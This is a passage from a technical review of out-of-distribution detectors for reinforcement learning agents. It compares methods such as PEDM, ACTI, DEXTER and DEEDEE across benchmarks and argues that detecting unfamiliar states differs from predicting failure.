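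Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on CartPole and three simulated robots, with changes such as altered gravity or scaled velocities. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) reports that PEDM beat the other detectors in almost all of these tests. On an earlier set of tests based mainly on sensor noise, it tied with a recurrent network that predicts several steps ahead.

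In the follow-up to OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues compared 15 detectors in six environments, from LunarLander to a simulated humanoid. They set the severity of each fault without looking at any detector's scores and chose their main comparisons in advance. They could control only four faults well enough in all six environments: sensor noise, dropped readings, shifted readings and stuck actuators.

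The paper's own detector, ACTI, trains one network to predict the next state and another to predict the previous one. It then measures how far the difference between the two networks' likelihoods is from its normal value at that point in the flight. Averaged over the four faults and six environments, ACTI had an AUROC of 0.958, PEDM 0.917 and kernel density 0.715. ACTI's advantage was largest on the mildest faults, where it scored 0.923 against 0.827 for PEDM. It was also about 127 times faster.

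Yet the backward prediction, which gave the method its name, turned out to be unnecessary. A version with only the forward network had a similar AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it instead. Much of the performance came from simpler steps:

- Averaging the score over the last 20 steps instead of using each step alone raised the AUROC by 0.040 and added about four steps of delay.
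- Comparing each score with normal scores from the same time step raised it by 0.009 and shortened the delay by 16 steps.
- Including the action raised it by 0.010 and shortened the delay by six steps.

The first two steps don't require a transition model, so engineers could also apply them to a posterior network's evidence. The gain from including the action also shows how much the scoring method matters. In a pilot study with one agent and no matched flights, the gain was 0.09, nine times the final figure. The agents in the main study almost always take the same action in a given state, so the action adds little information beyond the state. The action becomes important for faults such as delayed readings, which were not among the four in the main comparison.

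### A guarantee based on familiar transitions

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, go further by guaranteeing a detection rate. Their detector has five networks, each of which compresses the next state and reconstructs it using the current state as a guide. Reconstruction tends to be poor for transitions that were rare in training.

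To calibrate the detector, Prashant and colleagues run the agent in its training environment, sort the reconstruction errors and set the threshold a fraction δ of the way up the list. The detector flags a new transition when all five of its errors are at or above the threshold. They say this guarantees that the detector catches a share 1 − δ of OOD transitions.

The calibration data contain no OOD transitions, so they can't establish how many the detector will catch. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile of familiar errors. If unfamiliar errors tend to be at least as large as familiar ones, at least 95 per cent of them will exceed it. That assumption could fail if, for instance, a frozen sensor repeated a reading that the networks reconstruct unusually well. Familiar errors also exceed the threshold 95 per cent of the time. Requiring all five networks to agree would lower this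 false-alarm rate to 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, if their errors were independent, but it also lowers the detection rate. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate.

Their definition of OOD is also unusual. They distinguish between unfamiliar states and environments whose transitions have changed since training, and want one detector to cover both. But the first category also includes states the agent has visited often if what happens next is highly random. A gusty region would count as OOD even after thousands of practice flights, although its uncertainty is aleatoric.

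In LunarLander, the detector had an overall AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.761 for a dropout-based detector and 0.648 for PEDM. Its lead was less consistent for individual types of change. When random disturbances affected the agent's actions, DEXTER, described below, did better in three of the four environments. The tests also drew altered settings from ranges that include the training value. LunarLander's gravity, for example, was −10 in training and anywhere from −0.1 to −12 in the altered flights, so some flights labelled as OOD would hardly have differed from normal ones.

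### Patterns over time

Transition models usually examine one step at a time, so they can miss faults that only become apparent over several steps. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a smudge on a camera lens, which causes a run of similar errors rather than independent ones. They simulate this with autocorrelated noise,

Yₜ = φ · Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where εₜ is fresh random noise and φ determines how much of the last error carries over.

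With φ = 0.95, the error typically changes by about 0.32 standard deviations from one step to the next, compared with 1.41 for independent noise with the same overall spread. A detector that compares neighbouring states may therefore be less likely to flag the correlated noise. In tests by Nasvytis and colleagues, existing detectors, including PEDM, failed to identify such noise.

DEXTER treats each coordinate of the state as a separate time series. For every window of recent readings, it computes 794 statistics, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores the window by repeatedly splitting the data at random. Unusual windows tend to end up alone after fewer splits than typical ones. The final score is the average over all coordinates. A variant called DEXTER+C keeps a cumulative sum of the scores over time.

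Nasvytis and colleagues report that DEXTER reliably identified the correlated noise. It also did well in the follow-up to OOD-RL-Bench, with an average AUROC of 0.905, just below PEDM's. But on delayed LunarLander readings it scored 0.508, no better than kernel density, because a delayed time series has the same shape as the original. DEXTER is also slow, taking from 4 milliseconds per step in LunarLander to 117 milliseconds in an Atari-style game to compute its statistics, while PEDM typically took 0.2 milliseconds.

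Most of those statistics may be unnecessary. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, keep the isolation forests but replace the 794 statistics with two. One is the average of the window, and the other measures how similar the last reading is to the earlier ones:

similarity = s · exp(−d / σ²),

where d is the sum of squared differences between the last reading and the others, and s and σ set the scale.

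With s = σ = 1, five readings of 0 have an average of 0 and a similarity of 1. If the sensor develops a constant error of 1, the average becomes 1 and the similarity stays the same. If it jitters, giving 1, −1, 1, −1 and 0, the average is still 0 but the similarity falls to e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. Using both numbers therefore detects both faults. Aljaafari and colleagues report using about 600 times less computation than DEXTER and improving accuracy by an average of about 5 percentage points over strong baselines.

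Neither detector uses the agent's actions or compares one coordinate with another. Both would probably miss the lander in mid-air with its leg flags set to 1, because each coordinate's time series looks normal on its own.

### How the choice of anomaly changes the winner

The earlier benchmarks help explain why these results seem to conflict. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed the physics of simple tasks and corrupted the images in the game Pong, and found that ensembles performed best overall. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) tested detectors in common reinforcement learning environments with added sensor faults, such as noise, shutdown, miscalibration and drift, and physical changes, such as wind and altered gravity. The strongest detector was Danesh and Fern's own recurrent network, which uses the history of states to predict the next few.

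Haider and colleagues then added new changes to the dynamics, on which this recurrent network did much worse than PEDM. A year later, Nasvytis and colleagues introduced correlated noise, and DEXTER beat PEDM. Prashant and colleagues included rarely visited states and reported the best overall results for their own method. Each group introduced a detector together with tests of the weakness it was meant to fix. That is a reasonable way to make progress, but it makes ranking first in one paper weak evidence of how well a detector will do on faults chosen by other researchers.

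*How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) shows that the results also depend on the agent. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates an agent only on data from its current policy, so states that the agent visited early in training but has since learned to avoid may become unfamiliar again. A DQN with a large replay buffer keeps training on some of those states, so the same input can be in-distribution for one agent and OOD for the other.

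Bykovets and colleagues gave PPO agents several kinds of uncertainty estimate and tested them on four simulated robots with altered physics and on four Atari games. For the games, they used recordings of advanced levels that the agents had never reached, rather than artificial noise. Ensembles, which had done well in the 2021 benchmark, were unreliable. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the ensemble's disagreement about the value of a state had an AUROC of 0.17, so the ensemble was usually more uncertain in normal conditions than in altered ones.

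On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the same method scored 0.97, but this was because the agent had barely learned to walk. Its return was 129, compared with 2,959 for an ordinary agent, and its normal behaviour covered so few states that almost anything else looked unfamiliar. Detection scores should therefore always be reported with the agent's return.

Masksembles, the best method overall, creates a few overlapping versions of one network by switching off different fixed parts of it. Its AUROC for value uncertainty ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 in seven of the eight environments. In Space Invaders it was 0.58, and no other method exceeded 0.60. When Bykovets and colleagues tuned the methods with added noise instead of altered physics, the OOD states appeared easier to detect. The random-number test in the 2022 DQN study probably also made detection look easier.

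### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

All these benchmarks measure whether a detector detects a change, but a person relying on the alarm mainly wants to know whether the agent is about to fail.

Harmless situations can trigger alarms. In Bykovets and colleagues' tests, the Ant robot starts each episode slightly above the ground, and its value uncertainty is high until it lands, probably because its choice of action makes little difference in the air. An alarm based on this score could sound in every episode, even though the agent started every training episode the same way. New situations can be harmless too, such as a slightly heavier pole that the agent can still balance. If such an alarm hands control to a simpler controller, the result may even be less safe.

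Missed alarms are worse than false ones. If readings arrive ten steps late, a lander close to the ground could be about to crash while its observations still look like a routine descent, so a state-density detector would raise no alarm. Training on actual violations doesn't remove the problem, since SEVI's safety critic was trained this way and still missed 43 per cent of unsafe trajectories in the changed USB scenes.

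OOD-RL-Bench can't measure this difference for sensor faults, because it alters the readings after the flight. Kernel density scored 0.997 on shifted readings that had no effect on whether the lander crashed. The follow-up sets the severity of each fault by how much it changes the data, such as the distance between faulty and normal states, rather than by how much reward the agent loses.

A detector that perfectly identifies altered physics can still be a poor crash alarm. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 flights, 100 of them with altered physics. It crashes in 20 of the altered flights and, because of unlucky wind, in 20 of the 900 normal ones. A detector with an AUROC of 1 and a well-chosen threshold would flag exactly the 100 altered flights. It would warn of only half of the 40 crashes, and 80 of its 100 alarms would interrupt flights that would have landed safely.
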